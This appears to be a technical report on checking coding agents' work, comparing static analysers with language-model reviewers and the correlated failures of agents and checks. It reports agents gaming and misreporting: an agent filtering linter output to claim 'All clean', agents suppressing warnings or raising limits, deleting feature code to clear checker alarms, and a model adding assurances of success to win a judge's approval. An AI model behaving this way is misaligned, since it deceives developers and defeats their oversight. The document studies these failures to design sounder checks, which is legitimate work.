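In case r6827 from Yang and colleagues, an agent ran the linter Biome and kept only the output lines containing "Checked", which left "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." The agent reported "All clean." Later validation found a formatting error and showed that Biome can print the same summary alongside error messages.

Biome examined the real files, but the developer received only the agent's interpretation of a filtered excerpt of the output. The agent chose the command, which output to keep and how to describe the result, and a mistake in any of these choices could hide an error that Biome had found. So even a reliable linter does not meet the requirement to examine the code instead of the report if the agent runs it and summarises the result.

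The remedy is to run the linter again without the agent and use its full output. *Maintainability sensors for coding agents* (2026) describes a developer who does this. The agent gets feedback from type checkers, linters and tests as it works, and a separate server then repeats the checks on a clean machine.

Jarmak recommends storing each verdict with the code version, the checker version and the environment in which the checker ran. Without the code version, a genuine result can be used to support the wrong commit, as the health result was in case r4587. In Jarmak's scheme, an agent can mark its own work only as ready for verification, not as complete.

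### When both must fail at once

A false claim gets past a check only if the agent and the check fail on the same task. Suppose an agent makes a false claim in 20% of tasks, and in 10% of tasks the check would miss a false claim if the agent made one. If these failures are unrelated, a false claim gets through in 0.2 × 0.1 = 2% of tasks.

Multiplying the rates is valid only if the check is no more likely to be blind in tasks where the agent fails. For failure rates $p$ and $q$ with correlation $\varphi$, the general formula is:

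$$P(\text{both fail}) = pq + \varphi\sqrt{p(1-p)\,q(1-q)}$$

With $\varphi = 0.5$, a false claim gets through in 8% of tasks, and the check catches 120 of the 200 false claims instead of 180, even though its blind rate is still 10%. At worst, the agent fails in every task where the check is blind, and the check catches only 100.

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) applies this argument to a model reviewer from the same family as the coding agent. If the two models have the same blind spots, their joint miss rate approaches that of either one alone. A reviewer without a separate specification also has nothing to compare the code with except the code itself.

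### Separately written programs that fail together

Before language models existed, engineers proposed making critical software safer by having several teams write the same program and taking a majority vote on each output. This approach assumes that the programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in their 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

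Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that uses radar readings to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. They were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests and then ran on a million more. Six versions never failed, and 23 of the 27 were correct in more than 99.9% of the tests.

If version $i$ fails with probability $p_i$ and the failures are independent, the probability that two or more versions fail on the same test is:

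$$P_{\text{more}} = 1 - \prod_i (1-p_i) - \sum_i p_i \prod_{j \neq i} (1-p_j)$$

If these versions failed independently, more than one would fail the same test in about 126 of a million tests. Knight and Leveson counted 1,255 such tests, about 100 standard deviations more than expected.

About half of the faults Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the arithmetic has limited precision. The common faults affected versions from both universities. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification caused them, and suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. They did not reject voting, but warned that it may be less reliable than it would be if the programs failed independently, and that their result may not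 extend to other programs.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with five coding agents, 23 models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the initial tests. If those 48 had failed independently of one another, the researchers would have expected 115 coincident failures, but they counted 429.

Versions from different agents often failed on the same inputs. In 158 pairs of such versions, both failed at least once, and in 87 of those pairs the two failed on exactly the same inputs. The most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many versions used the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller one is enough if the points form an obtuse triangle.

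Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single version to 131 for a group of three. But the worst groups failed on 419 inputs, because at least two of their three members were wrong on each one.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming problems of intermediate difficulty. A vote among three programs achieved 43% of the improvement it would have achieved if their failures had been independent, or 27% when the same model wrote all three. Changing the prompt had almost no effect on which tests the programs failed.

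### Shared errors outside programming

Language models also share errors when they estimate or forecast. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of models from three companies, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 typical between human forecasters. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports 0.83 for models estimating quantities, or about 0.65 when measured with methods that limit the influence of extreme values. Some of this correlation may come from the questions, since a surprising outcome pushes every forecaster's error in the same direction.

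*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more errors when they are more accurate or come from the same developer. Replacing a model reviewer with a better one may therefore reduce the reviewer's errors but increase the proportion that the agent also makes.

A model can often recognise vulnerabilities in code it wrote itself. In *Broken by Default* (2026), models reviewed 89 pieces of their own code that a solver had proved vulnerable, and recognised 70 as vulnerable. They had specific instructions to look for security problems. The experiment doesn't measure false alarms, because none of the 89 pieces was safe.

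In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and scripts written by one model. Two fresh reviews by that model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a strong model from another company found 56.7%. But two reviews by the outside model were not significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the outside model's ability may explain the gain just as well as its independence does.

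### How far program analysis escapes

Program analysis doesn't learn from the text that trained the agent. A model that reads `dedupe(rows)` may infer from the name that the page has no duplicates, but liveness analysis would give the same result if the function were called `f`. The analysis fails for other reasons, such as a missing edge in the call graph or a second name for the same object. This is a good reason to expect its errors to correlate less with the agent's than a model reviewer's would, but none of the studies above measured this.

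The agent and the tool can still lack the same information. For example, if a settings file caps `fetch`'s limit and neither of them reads that file, both can miss that raising the limit had no effect.

Even when the graph search is correct, a model can also introduce its own error by choosing the wrong query. An agent might count its own tests as entry points, which makes `export_csv` reachable, or check whether the new default affects any page when the claim was only about `/findings`.

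Tools made by humans often contain choices made by a model. In *Maintainability sensors for coding agents*, the developer used AI to write the test suite and the rules for which modules may import which others. A tool applies the rules mechanically, but a misunderstanding in a rule would affect every result.

To limit this, a developer can take the entry points from the web framework and the deployment files, and list the important outputs before the agent starts. A model can still write the query, preferably from the user's request and without seeing the agent's report. The developer should then test the query on a version where the answer is known. For example, a query meant to confirm that users can export findings must fail on the pre-edit version.

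Even a completely independent check is of little use if it rarely detects the problem. Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026), in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, ran the analysers Semgrep and Bandit on programs that three models had written. On one benchmark, 62–87% of the working programs failed a security test, but the analysers flagged at most 5.6% of those insecure programs.

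### Rules, suppressions and results

Many linters let a programmer suppress a warning by adding a comment to the code. This is often legitimate, because the warning may be a false alarm. But if a coding agent can add these comments, the absence of a warning may reflect the agent's judgment instead of the tool's.

In *Maintainability sensors for coding agents*, a developer let an agent suppress some warnings, if it gave a reason, and raise limits such as the maximum length of a function. The agent often raised the limit on function complexity, although it suggested good ways to simplify the code when the developer pressed it. The developer later noticed that the message for this limit, unlike the others, didn't tell the agent to treat an increase as an exception. The suppressions and raised limits turned out to be a good place to start a code review.

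*CodeCureAgent* (2025) presents an agent that decides whether warnings are correct and suppresses those it considers false alarms. Its instructions favour suppressing a single line, because a suppression that covers a whole class can also hide warnings about code added later.

Instructions alone cannot make a check independent, because the agent might not follow them. A developer can deny the agent permission to change the rules, as Wynter did by making the projects' rule files read-only. The final check can also ignore any new suppression until a person approves it.

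The results need the same protection. In Jarmak's scheme, nobody can change a verdict once the checker has issued it. If a version fails, the agent submits a corrected version under a new identifier, and that version gets its own verdict.

### When the check becomes the target

An agent can also satisfy a check without editing the check's rules. Suppose a developer tells the agent to clear the alarm on `dedupe(rows)`. The agent could assign the result to `rows`, which would remove the duplicates, or delete the line. Either change clears the alarm, but deleting the line leaves the duplicates on the page.

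Wynter measured how often agents choose deletion. In each run, an agent worked on one of 25 pull requests with planted defects. Working alone, it had instructions to review the changes and fix any problems. In the other runs, it had instructions to fix the findings of CodeAssure, the commercial checker from Wynter's employer. CodeAssure can also warn the agent that it has removed a newly added file, and Wynter ran the experiment with that deletion check on and off. The table shows in how many of 125 runs the defect disappeared because the agent had removed part of the new feature, usually by deleting or emptying a file:

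| Model | Alone | With findings, deletion check off | With findings, deletion check on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13 | 19 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 31 | 29 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 44 | 17 | 0 |

Sonnet and Fable deleted even more when they worked alone, so the checker was not the only cause of the deletions. But it did not prevent them until it treated a missing file as a problem. With the deletion check off, 86–100% of runs would have counted as successes if judged only by whether the defect was gone. Agents removed the defect and kept the new files in only 71–86% of runs.

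Lunghi and colleagues found that models may follow a warning that contradicts the task. In one of their methods, Semgrep checked the code after the model wrote each line. If Semgrep raised a warning, the system discarded the flagged line and everything after it, added the warning to the prompt, and let the model continue.

One benchmark required web servers to accept connections from other machines, which Semgrep flags as a risk. The models had instructions to follow a warning only if it did not conflict with the task, but they removed the required setting in 79 of the 83 cases where Semgrep had flagged it and the program written without guidance had worked. For DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, the most capable of the three models, the share of working applications fell from 65.9% to 48.0%.

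On another benchmark, the same method raised the share of DeepSeek's programs that worked and triggered no analyser warnings from 10.0% to 57.1%. But the share that worked and were secure, according to a separate judge, rose only from 52.5% to 64.4%. So most of the apparent improvement came from avoiding warnings rather than improving security. The judge, a language model, is not fully reliable, but it agreed with each of two human experts more often than the experts agreed with each other.

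Lunghi and colleagues say that using the same analysers both to guide the models and to measure security would be an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes unreliable once it becomes a target. Their experiments used single programs and no full coding agents, so the size of the effect may differ in ordinary work.

Training can have a similar effect. Yang and colleagues cite Qwen-AgentWorld, in which a model learning to predict tool outputs began adding assurances of success to its predictions. The model judging these predictions gave them higher scores, but they were no more accurate.

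### Separating feedback from acceptance

Hiding every check from the agent would keep the checks independent but deprive the agent of useful feedback, so it is better to give it some checks as feedback and keep others for deciding whether to accept the work. In Wynter's experiment, CodeAssure's findings and deletion check increased how often a run produced a repair that compiled and kept the feature, from 45% to 93% of runs for Fable and from 26% to 69% for Haiku.

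Acceptance checks have to differ in substance from the checks that guided the agent. When Semgrep guided DeepSeek, the share of programs that Semgrep flagged fell from 90.0% to 31.1%, and the share that Bandit flagged fell by exactly the same amount. Bandit was not used for guidance, but the two tools have similar rules for the most common problems. A second linter with the same rules is therefore not an independent check on an agent that has worked to satisfy the first.

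Wynter's results show that a deletion check works for whole files but can miss smaller removals. In 21 of the Python repairs, the agent kept the file but deleted the behaviour the pull request was meant to add. Comparing functions and slices as well as files would catch more of these cases. The deletion check also led Fable to rewrite code it would otherwise have deleted, and nine of those rewrites did not compile. The agents had no compiler, and giving them one might have prevented these failures.

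Lunghi and colleagues recommend removing warnings that conflict with the task before they reach the model, since telling the model to ignore them was not enough. They also suggest letting the model dispute a warning by explaining why the specification requires the flagged code. That could reduce the damage from false alarms, but somebody other than the agent would have to judge the explanation.

Behavioural tests cover much of what remains, as long as the agent cannot edit them. A test that loads the findings page with two copies of a finding would fail if the agent had deleted the call to `dedupe`. In the web server example, a request from another machine would fail if the agent had removed the required setting, even though Semgrep no longer gave a warning.

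## False alarms and misses, compared with review by a language model

The chance that an alarm is correct depends on the check and on the share of changes that are faulty. If faults are rare, even a check with a low false-alarm rate can raise more false alarms than correct ones.

### How much an alarm proves

In an invented example, a coding agent submits 1,000 changes, 50 of which have no effect, and a check finds 45 of those 50. If the check raises a false alarm on 10% of the other 950 changes, the developer gets 140 alarms, of which 45 are right (32%). If the false-alarm rate is 2%, the developer gets 64 alarms, of which 45 are right (70%).

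If $b$ is the share of changes without effect, $r$ the check's recall and $f$ its false-alarm rate, then its precision, the share of alarms that are right, is:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{b\,r}{b\,r + (1-b)\,f}$$

The table keeps the recall at 90% and varies the other two numbers:

| Changes without effect, per 1,000 | False-alarm rate | Alarms | Correct alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
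| 50 | 10% | 140 | 45 | 32% |
| 50 | 2% | 64 | 45 | 70% |
| 200 | 10% | 260 | 180 | 69% |
| 10 | 2% | 29 | 9 | 31% |

A published precision figure holds only for code with a similar share of faults. In many benchmarks, half of the programs are faulty, so a check that does well there can have low precision in ordinary work, where faults are less common.

Even the imprecise check in the first row is informative when it raises no alarm. Of the 860 changes it does not flag, only 5 (0.6%) have no effect, compared with 5% of all changes.

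The false-alarm rate also varies by project. At least 113 of Joern's 123 "unreachable" verdicts on asciinema were wrong, so their precision was at most 8%.

### How many false alarms developers tolerate

Google requires the static analysers in its code-review system to keep false alarms below 10% of warnings, according to *Tricorder* (Sadowski, van Gogh and colleagues, 2015). It counts a warning as false if the developer chooses not to act on it, even if the warning is technically correct. Bessey, Block and colleagues (2010), who built the commercial analyser Coverity, write in *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* that users start to ignore a tool when more than about 30% of its warnings are false.

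These limits are shares of warnings, whereas the 10% in the invented example was a share of sound changes. The check with 32% precision would exceed both limits, since 68% of its alarms are false. The check with 70% precision would just meet Coverity's limit but exceed Google's.

The timing of a warning also affects whether developers fix it. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (Distefano, Fähndrich and colleagues, 2019) reports that developers fixed about 70% of the warnings from the analyser Infer when it posted them on code changes under review, but almost none when they received them as a separate list.

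General-purpose tools can fall far short of these limits. Lenarduzzi, Lujan and colleagues (2021), in *A Critical Comparison on Six Static Analysis Tools*, ran six tools on 47 Java projects and got 13.6 million warnings. They then judged a sample from each tool by hand:

| Tool | Warnings judged | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Checkstyle | 384 | 86% |
| FindBugs | 379 | 57% |
| PMD | 384 | 52% |
| Coverity Scan | 367 | 37% |
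| Better Code Hub | 375 | 29% |
| SonarQube | 384 | 18% |

Checkstyle scored highest because it mostly reports simple facts, such as wrong indentation, that rarely affect what a program does. Many false alarms from the other tools came from missing context. PMD required the word "Abstract" in the names of certain classes, although some projects had other naming rules. FindBugs warned about unchecked type conversions even though the developers had ensured elsewhere that the conversions could not fail.

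Only about 4% of the warnings from FindBugs and from Coverity Scan concerned code without effect (dead stores), and the study gives no separate precision for them. ValueCheck is a better guide to precision here because it looks only for unused values. Developers confirmed 73% of its warnings as bugs.

A second tool does little to help sort correct warnings from false ones, because the tools rarely report the same thing. The largest overlap, between FindBugs and PMD, was 9.4% of the possible maximum. A warning that only one tool gives may still be correct.

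### A model reviewer that reads the agent's records

A model reviewer is a language model that judges another agent's code or report. The most recent accuracy figures are for FaithDetector, which Yang and colleagues built on GPT-6 Astra, a late-2026 model. FaithDetector receives the full work report and the record of the conversation and tool use that preceded it. It picks out the claims, compares each with the record, and returns a verdict with reasons and evidence. Its instructions draw on the eleven kinds of unfaithful claim.

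For comparison, the researchers gave the same model the same material and asked, "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?" The published percentages imply these counts for 2,356 claims, 484 of them unfaithful:

| | FaithDetector | Plain prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alarms | 421 | 289 |
| False alarms | 42 | 78 |
| Misses | 63 | 195 |
| Precision | 90.93% | 78.75% |
| Recall | 86.98% | 59.71% |

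FaithDetector raised a false alarm on 2.2% of the faithful claims. Its precision is high partly because a fifth of the claims in the sample were unfaithful. If only 5% had been unfaithful, the same error rates would have given a precision of 67%.

In one false alarm, FaithDetector flagged a claim that `npm install` had generated `package-lock.json` because nobody had confirmed that the file existed afterwards. The record showed that the file was missing beforehand and that the installation succeeded. The annotators accepted the claim because the command normally creates that file. The plain prompt flagged neither this claim nor the false claim about "infinite scroll", which FaithDetector caught.

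Yang and colleagues warn that their labels may share errors with the detector. The labels also record whether the evidence supports a claim, which is not always the same as whether the claim is true. In the web page example, suppose the agent never opened the code that passes 100 to `fetch`. A reviewer with only the agent's records could flag the claim about 20,000 findings as unsupported, but not show that it was false. A search of the call graph would find the caller.

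### Models that reject correct code

Earlier models raised far more false alarms when they judged code by reading it. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models more than 700 programming tasks, each with one correct and one faulty solution. The models had to decide, without running the code, whether each solution met the written requirement. One prompt asked only for yes or no, and a longer one also asked for an explanation and a corrected version if the answer was no.

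Jin and Chen use "false positive" for accepting faulty code, which is a miss in the terms used here. The table shows how often three of the models rejected correct solutions from two collections of tasks, HumanEval and MBPP:

| Model | HumanEval, yes or no | HumanEval, with explanation and fix | MBPP, yes or no | MBPP, with explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 73.2% | 35.9% | 87.9% |
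| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 36.0% | 58.5% | 62.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 34.1% | 34.7% | 39.6% |

The longer prompt made these models stricter. On HumanEval, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted 2.4% of the faulty solutions with the short prompt and 0.6% with the long one. On MBPP, GPT-4o accepted 19 faulty solutions with the short prompt and almost none with the long one, but the number of correct solutions it rejected rose from 184 to 451.

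Half of the solutions in this test were faulty. If only 50 of 1,000 solutions were faulty, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the short prompt would raise 298 alarms at its HumanEval error rates, and 49 of them (16%) would be correct.

Nearly half of the explanations for rejecting correct code were claims of a logic error, often without an example of the code failing. Another 14% relied on a requirement that was not in the task. Vague task descriptions may partly explain some of these rejections.

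These results are now mainly of historical interest because GPT-4o dates from 2024 and the newest of the five models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. With GPT-6 Astra, FaithDetector produced fewer false alarms and fewer misses than the plain prompt. Its instructions were more detailed, but its procedure also differed in other ways.

### Models on real code reviews

In *From Static to Dynamic*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested models on MCR-Bench, a collection of 2,269 review tasks from merged pull requests. Each pull request had gone through at least two rounds of comments and revisions. The models had to find the defects that human reviewers had raised and work out which ones later commits had fixed.

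Claude Haiku 4.5 was the best model at finding defects, with a precision of 57.9% and a recall of 63.0%. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.551 out of 1. GPT-5.2 was second with 0.542. Both models are about a year old.

The measured precision may be too low, because a real defect that no human reviewer mentioned would count as a false alarm. Nearly two-thirds of the defects concerned comments, layout, code structure or missing tests, so the scores are weak evidence of how well a model detects a change that has no effect.

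Of the false alarms, 32.5% concerned a problem that a later commit had already fixed. Of the misses, 23.4% involved effects in other files, 15.2% came from mistaking a partial fix for a complete one, and 6.5% came from relying on the developer's word without checking the code.

Call graphs and slices are designed to find effects in other files, and they don't depend on what the developer says. Partial fixes are harder for program analysis to detect, because a tool can list the cases the new code handles but can't determine which cases the code should handle without a specification.

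### Direct comparisons

Three studies ran static tools and language models on the same code. None used agents' edits that turned out to have no effect.

The closest is the dead-code study by Chen and colleagues, who designed the 62 patterns of hidden unreachable code. They used programs in Python and Java that people had submitted to programming websites. They compared static tools with GPT-4o and with their own system, DCE-LLM:

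| | Unused code, precision | Unused code, recall | Unreachable code, precision | Unreachable code, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static tools | 100% | 100% | 100% | 6.0% |
| GPT-4o | 36.2% | 47.2% | 52.1% | 83.0% |
| DCE-LLM | 94.3% | 93.7% | 97.5% | 95.9% |

The static tools' perfect scores for unused code don't measure their accuracy, because the researchers used those tools to label the code. The researchers also assumed the tools' precision on unreachable code instead of measuring it. The tools' low recall on unreachable code is artificial too, because the researchers inserted blocks designed to get past such tools. The test therefore favours the static tools on unused code and the models on unreachable code.

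DCE-LLM's scores come mostly from CodeBERT, a small model that the researchers had trained on similar programs. CodeBERT flags suspicious code, then removes or masks one line at a time to find the line responsible. A larger language model reviews the result and writes an explanation and a repair, but removing this larger model hardly changed the detection scores. CodeBERT reads at most 512 tokens (short pieces of text) at once, so it could not detect whether another file calls `export_csv`.

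Gnieciak and Szandala (2025), in *Large Language Models Versus Static Code Analysis Tools*, compared three static tools and three models on ten small C# projects with 63 known vulnerabilities. The published counts for the ten projects add up to these totals:

| Tool or model | Reports | Correct | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SonarQube | 15 | 13 | 87% | 21% |
| CodeQL | 26 | 21 | 81% | 33% |
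| Snyk Code | 57 | 42 | 74% | 67% |
| GPT-4.1 | 74 | 55 | 74% | 87% |
| Mistral Large | 61 | 48 | 79% | 76% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 70 | 52 | 74% | 83% |

The models found more of the vulnerabilities, but a slightly higher share of the reports from SonarQube and CodeQL were correct. The paper's averages still put all three models ahead on precision, because the averages count a tool's precision as zero on any project where it reported nothing.

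Each project had at most about 5,300 characters, so a model could read a whole project at once. The models named the right file but always gave the wrong line numbers, which the researchers did not count as errors. In some false alarms, the models described up-to-date libraries as outdated. All three models are from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

SonarQube's precision was 87% in this study, which counted only vulnerabilities, but 18% in the Java study, which included SonarQube's many warnings about style and structure. A general tool's overall precision is therefore a poor guide to the precision of any one of its rules.

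The third comparison is from *AIRA* (Parris, 2026). AIRA is a static scanner for code that hides failures, such as a function that reports "ok" after failing to save a record. Parris ran the scanner and the model MiniMax M2 on the same files. In the three files that Parris tested individually, the scanner reported failures on 22 checks, and the model marked 17 of those checks as passed.

Parris concludes that the model overlooks failures because AI-written code tends to hide them. But Parris does not show that the scanner's findings were correct, and acknowledges that some of the patterns the scanner flags are intentional. The 17 disagreements could be misses by the model or false alarms by the scanner. A developer could find out by making the save fail and checking what the function returns.

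The paper also says that the scanner reported 44 times as many findings as the model. That ratio matches the results for one folder, where the scanner reported 222 findings and the model reported 5. For the whole repository, the model reported none, but the prompt had been cut short.

### Practical differences

A static tool can determine that nothing reads the list returned by `dedupe`, but it can't tell that the claim "the most severe findings come first" gets the sort order wrong unless somebody has written that requirement as a property. A model reviewer can compare the claim with the code directly. It can also read the user's request, which matters for claims that a task is complete. But checking that nothing in a large project calls a function requires an exhaustive search, which a static tool does systematically and a model may cut short.

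**Repeatability.** A static tool normally gives the same result each time it analyses the same code with the same settings, unless it reaches a time limit. Language models can give different answers to the same question. Li and colleagues ran each method three times per warning and used the majority result. When Zheng and colleagues used a model to label defects, they ran it three times and discarded every task on which the results differed.

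Because of this variation, an agent that may repeat the review until it passes can get a false claim accepted. If attempts are independent, a reviewer that catches a false claim 87% of the time would pass it at least once in five attempts with a probability of $1 - 0.87^5$, or about 50%. Real reviewers tend to repeat their errors, so the actual risk is probably lower, but the first verdict should still be the one that counts.

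Simple linters take about a second per project, but deeper analysis can take longer than review by a language model. CodeQL took more than three minutes for each of the small C# projects, while GPT-4.1 took between 4 and 18 seconds. CodeQL may be faster than the model on larger programs, because much of its running time is fixed, while a model has more text to read.

Misses also take time to resolve. Yang and colleagues found that when users challenged an unfaithful claim, resolving the problem took an average of 4.3 further user messages and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time. The median time was 5.6 minutes, and neither time includes the user's own work between messages.

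When a static tool finds that code is reachable, it can list the calls that lead to it as evidence. A finding that code is unreachable is harder to verify because the evidence is the absence of a path. For such an alarm, the tool should at least list the entry points it used and the calls it couldn't resolve. A model can explain its finding in ordinary language, but a fluent explanation may be wrong, as when models reported logic errors in correct code. FaithDetector's quotations from the record are more useful because a developer can look them up.

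Small changes to a prompt can change a model's verdict, whereas renaming `dedupe` would not change the result of liveness analysis. When Chen and colleagues added three worked examples to the prompt for GPT-4o, its recall on unreachable code fell from 83.0% to 36.5%. Static tools are similarly sensitive to their settings, and the choice of entry points can change hundreds of verdicts, but those settings are explicit, so a developer can inspect them.

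### A model proposes and an analyser decides

EVIDENT, the system Li and colleagues used to filter warnings about Android device drivers, relies on the analyser Frama-C for the final decision. The model only writes the harness, a small program that Frama-C examines.

One of the bugs shows why the model should not decide whether a warning is real. The code, in an Android audio driver, looks safe, and both a model-based filter and human reviewers had dismissed the warning about it. The driver rejects any number above 16, then uses the number as the upper limit of a loop that writes to a list with 16 places. The check uses a 64-bit number, but the loop uses a 32-bit one. The value $-(2^{32}-17)$ passes the check because it is negative, but becomes 17 when shortened to 32 bits, so the loop writes past the end of the list.

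A model could make the same mistake in the harness by limiting the input to values from 0 to 16. Frama-C would correctly find no error in that harness, although the real program has one. EVIDENT therefore tests each harness before relying on it:

- Numbers that come from outside must be able to take every value that their type allows.
- The line with the reported error must be reachable.
- The harness must not skip an intermediate step of the reported data flow and still reach a later one.

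If a harness fails, the model gets an explanation and tries again. If it can't produce an acceptable one, EVIDENT keeps the warning.

With GPT-5.5, 98 of the 200 warnings remained, including all 40 bugs, so the share of real bugs rose from 20% to 41%. The researchers also tested filters that let GPT-5.5 make the final decision. Those filters discarded 11 to 18 of the 40 bugs, but their accuracy was 2.0 to 5.5 percentage points higher because they also dismissed more false alarms, and a discarded bug lowers accuracy only as much as a remaining false alarm does.

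Weaker models made EVIDENT less useful but did not make it lose bugs. GPT-5.4 mini left 47 warnings unresolved, compared with one for GPT-5.5. The evidence is limited, however, because 39 of the 40 bugs came from two groups of drivers. Even if the 40 were a random sample, losing none of them would be compatible with a true loss rate of up to about 7%. The tests also can't prove that a harness includes every relevant run of the original program.

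EVIDENT is slower and more expensive than an ordinary linter. Frama-C took about ten minutes per warning on average, and GPT-5.5 cost about $0.50. The general-purpose coding agent Codex, one of the filters in the comparison, cost about $1.20 per warning.

If a similar filter worked as well on the first invented example, it would remove 61 of the 95 false alarms and keep the 45 correct ones. The developer would then have 79 alarms, of which 57% would be correct.

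An alarm that an edit has no effect is easier to dismiss safely than a bug warning. An analyser can dismiss a bug warning only by ruling out the error in every run, whereas one input that gives different outputs in the old and new versions is enough to dismiss the alarm, provided the program is otherwise repeatable. A language model can suggest inputs, and ordinary software can run both versions and compare the outputs. If the suggestions are poor, the outputs match and the alarm stays.

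For example, if a tool wrongly reports `list_findings` as unreachable, a model could suggest requesting the address `/findings`, and the server log would show that the function ran. No request would make `export_csv` run. CGRizz, which explains missing calls in call graphs, divides the work similarly.

### An analyser reports and a model decides

In the opposite arrangement, a model makes the judgement using an analyser's output. The filters that lost 11 to 18 bugs worked this way. So does Hybrid-Review, which collects static warnings about the changed code and gives them to a model that writes the review. Zheng and colleagues tested it on MCR-Bench with six models, and it scored lower than a plain prompt with every one. Claude Haiku 4.5's F1 score fell from 0.551 to 0.243, and GPT-5.2's from 0.542 to 0.275.

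The warnings may not be the main cause of the lower scores. PR-Agent, a review system tested without static warnings, also scored lower than the plain prompt with five of the six models. Both systems were designed to review a pull request once, but MCR-Bench requires a reviewer to follow it through several rounds. Static warnings also do little to catch the many defects in naming, comments or missing tests.

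A model has to judge whether the developer intended a difference in behaviour, as in Testora, because no analyser can determine intent from the code alone. Testora's false alarms show that a person still has to review the model's verdicts.

Running the code can also test a model's objection to it. Jin and Chen propose a filter for cases where a model rejects a solution and supplies a corrected version. The filter runs both versions on the existing tests and on additional tests based on the requirement. Suppose a model reviewer rejects a working `dedupe` function and rewrites it. If the original passes every test and the rewrite fails one, the results support the original. If both pass every test, the original may still fail on a case that no test covers, and the reviewer should have to supply an input that makes it fail.
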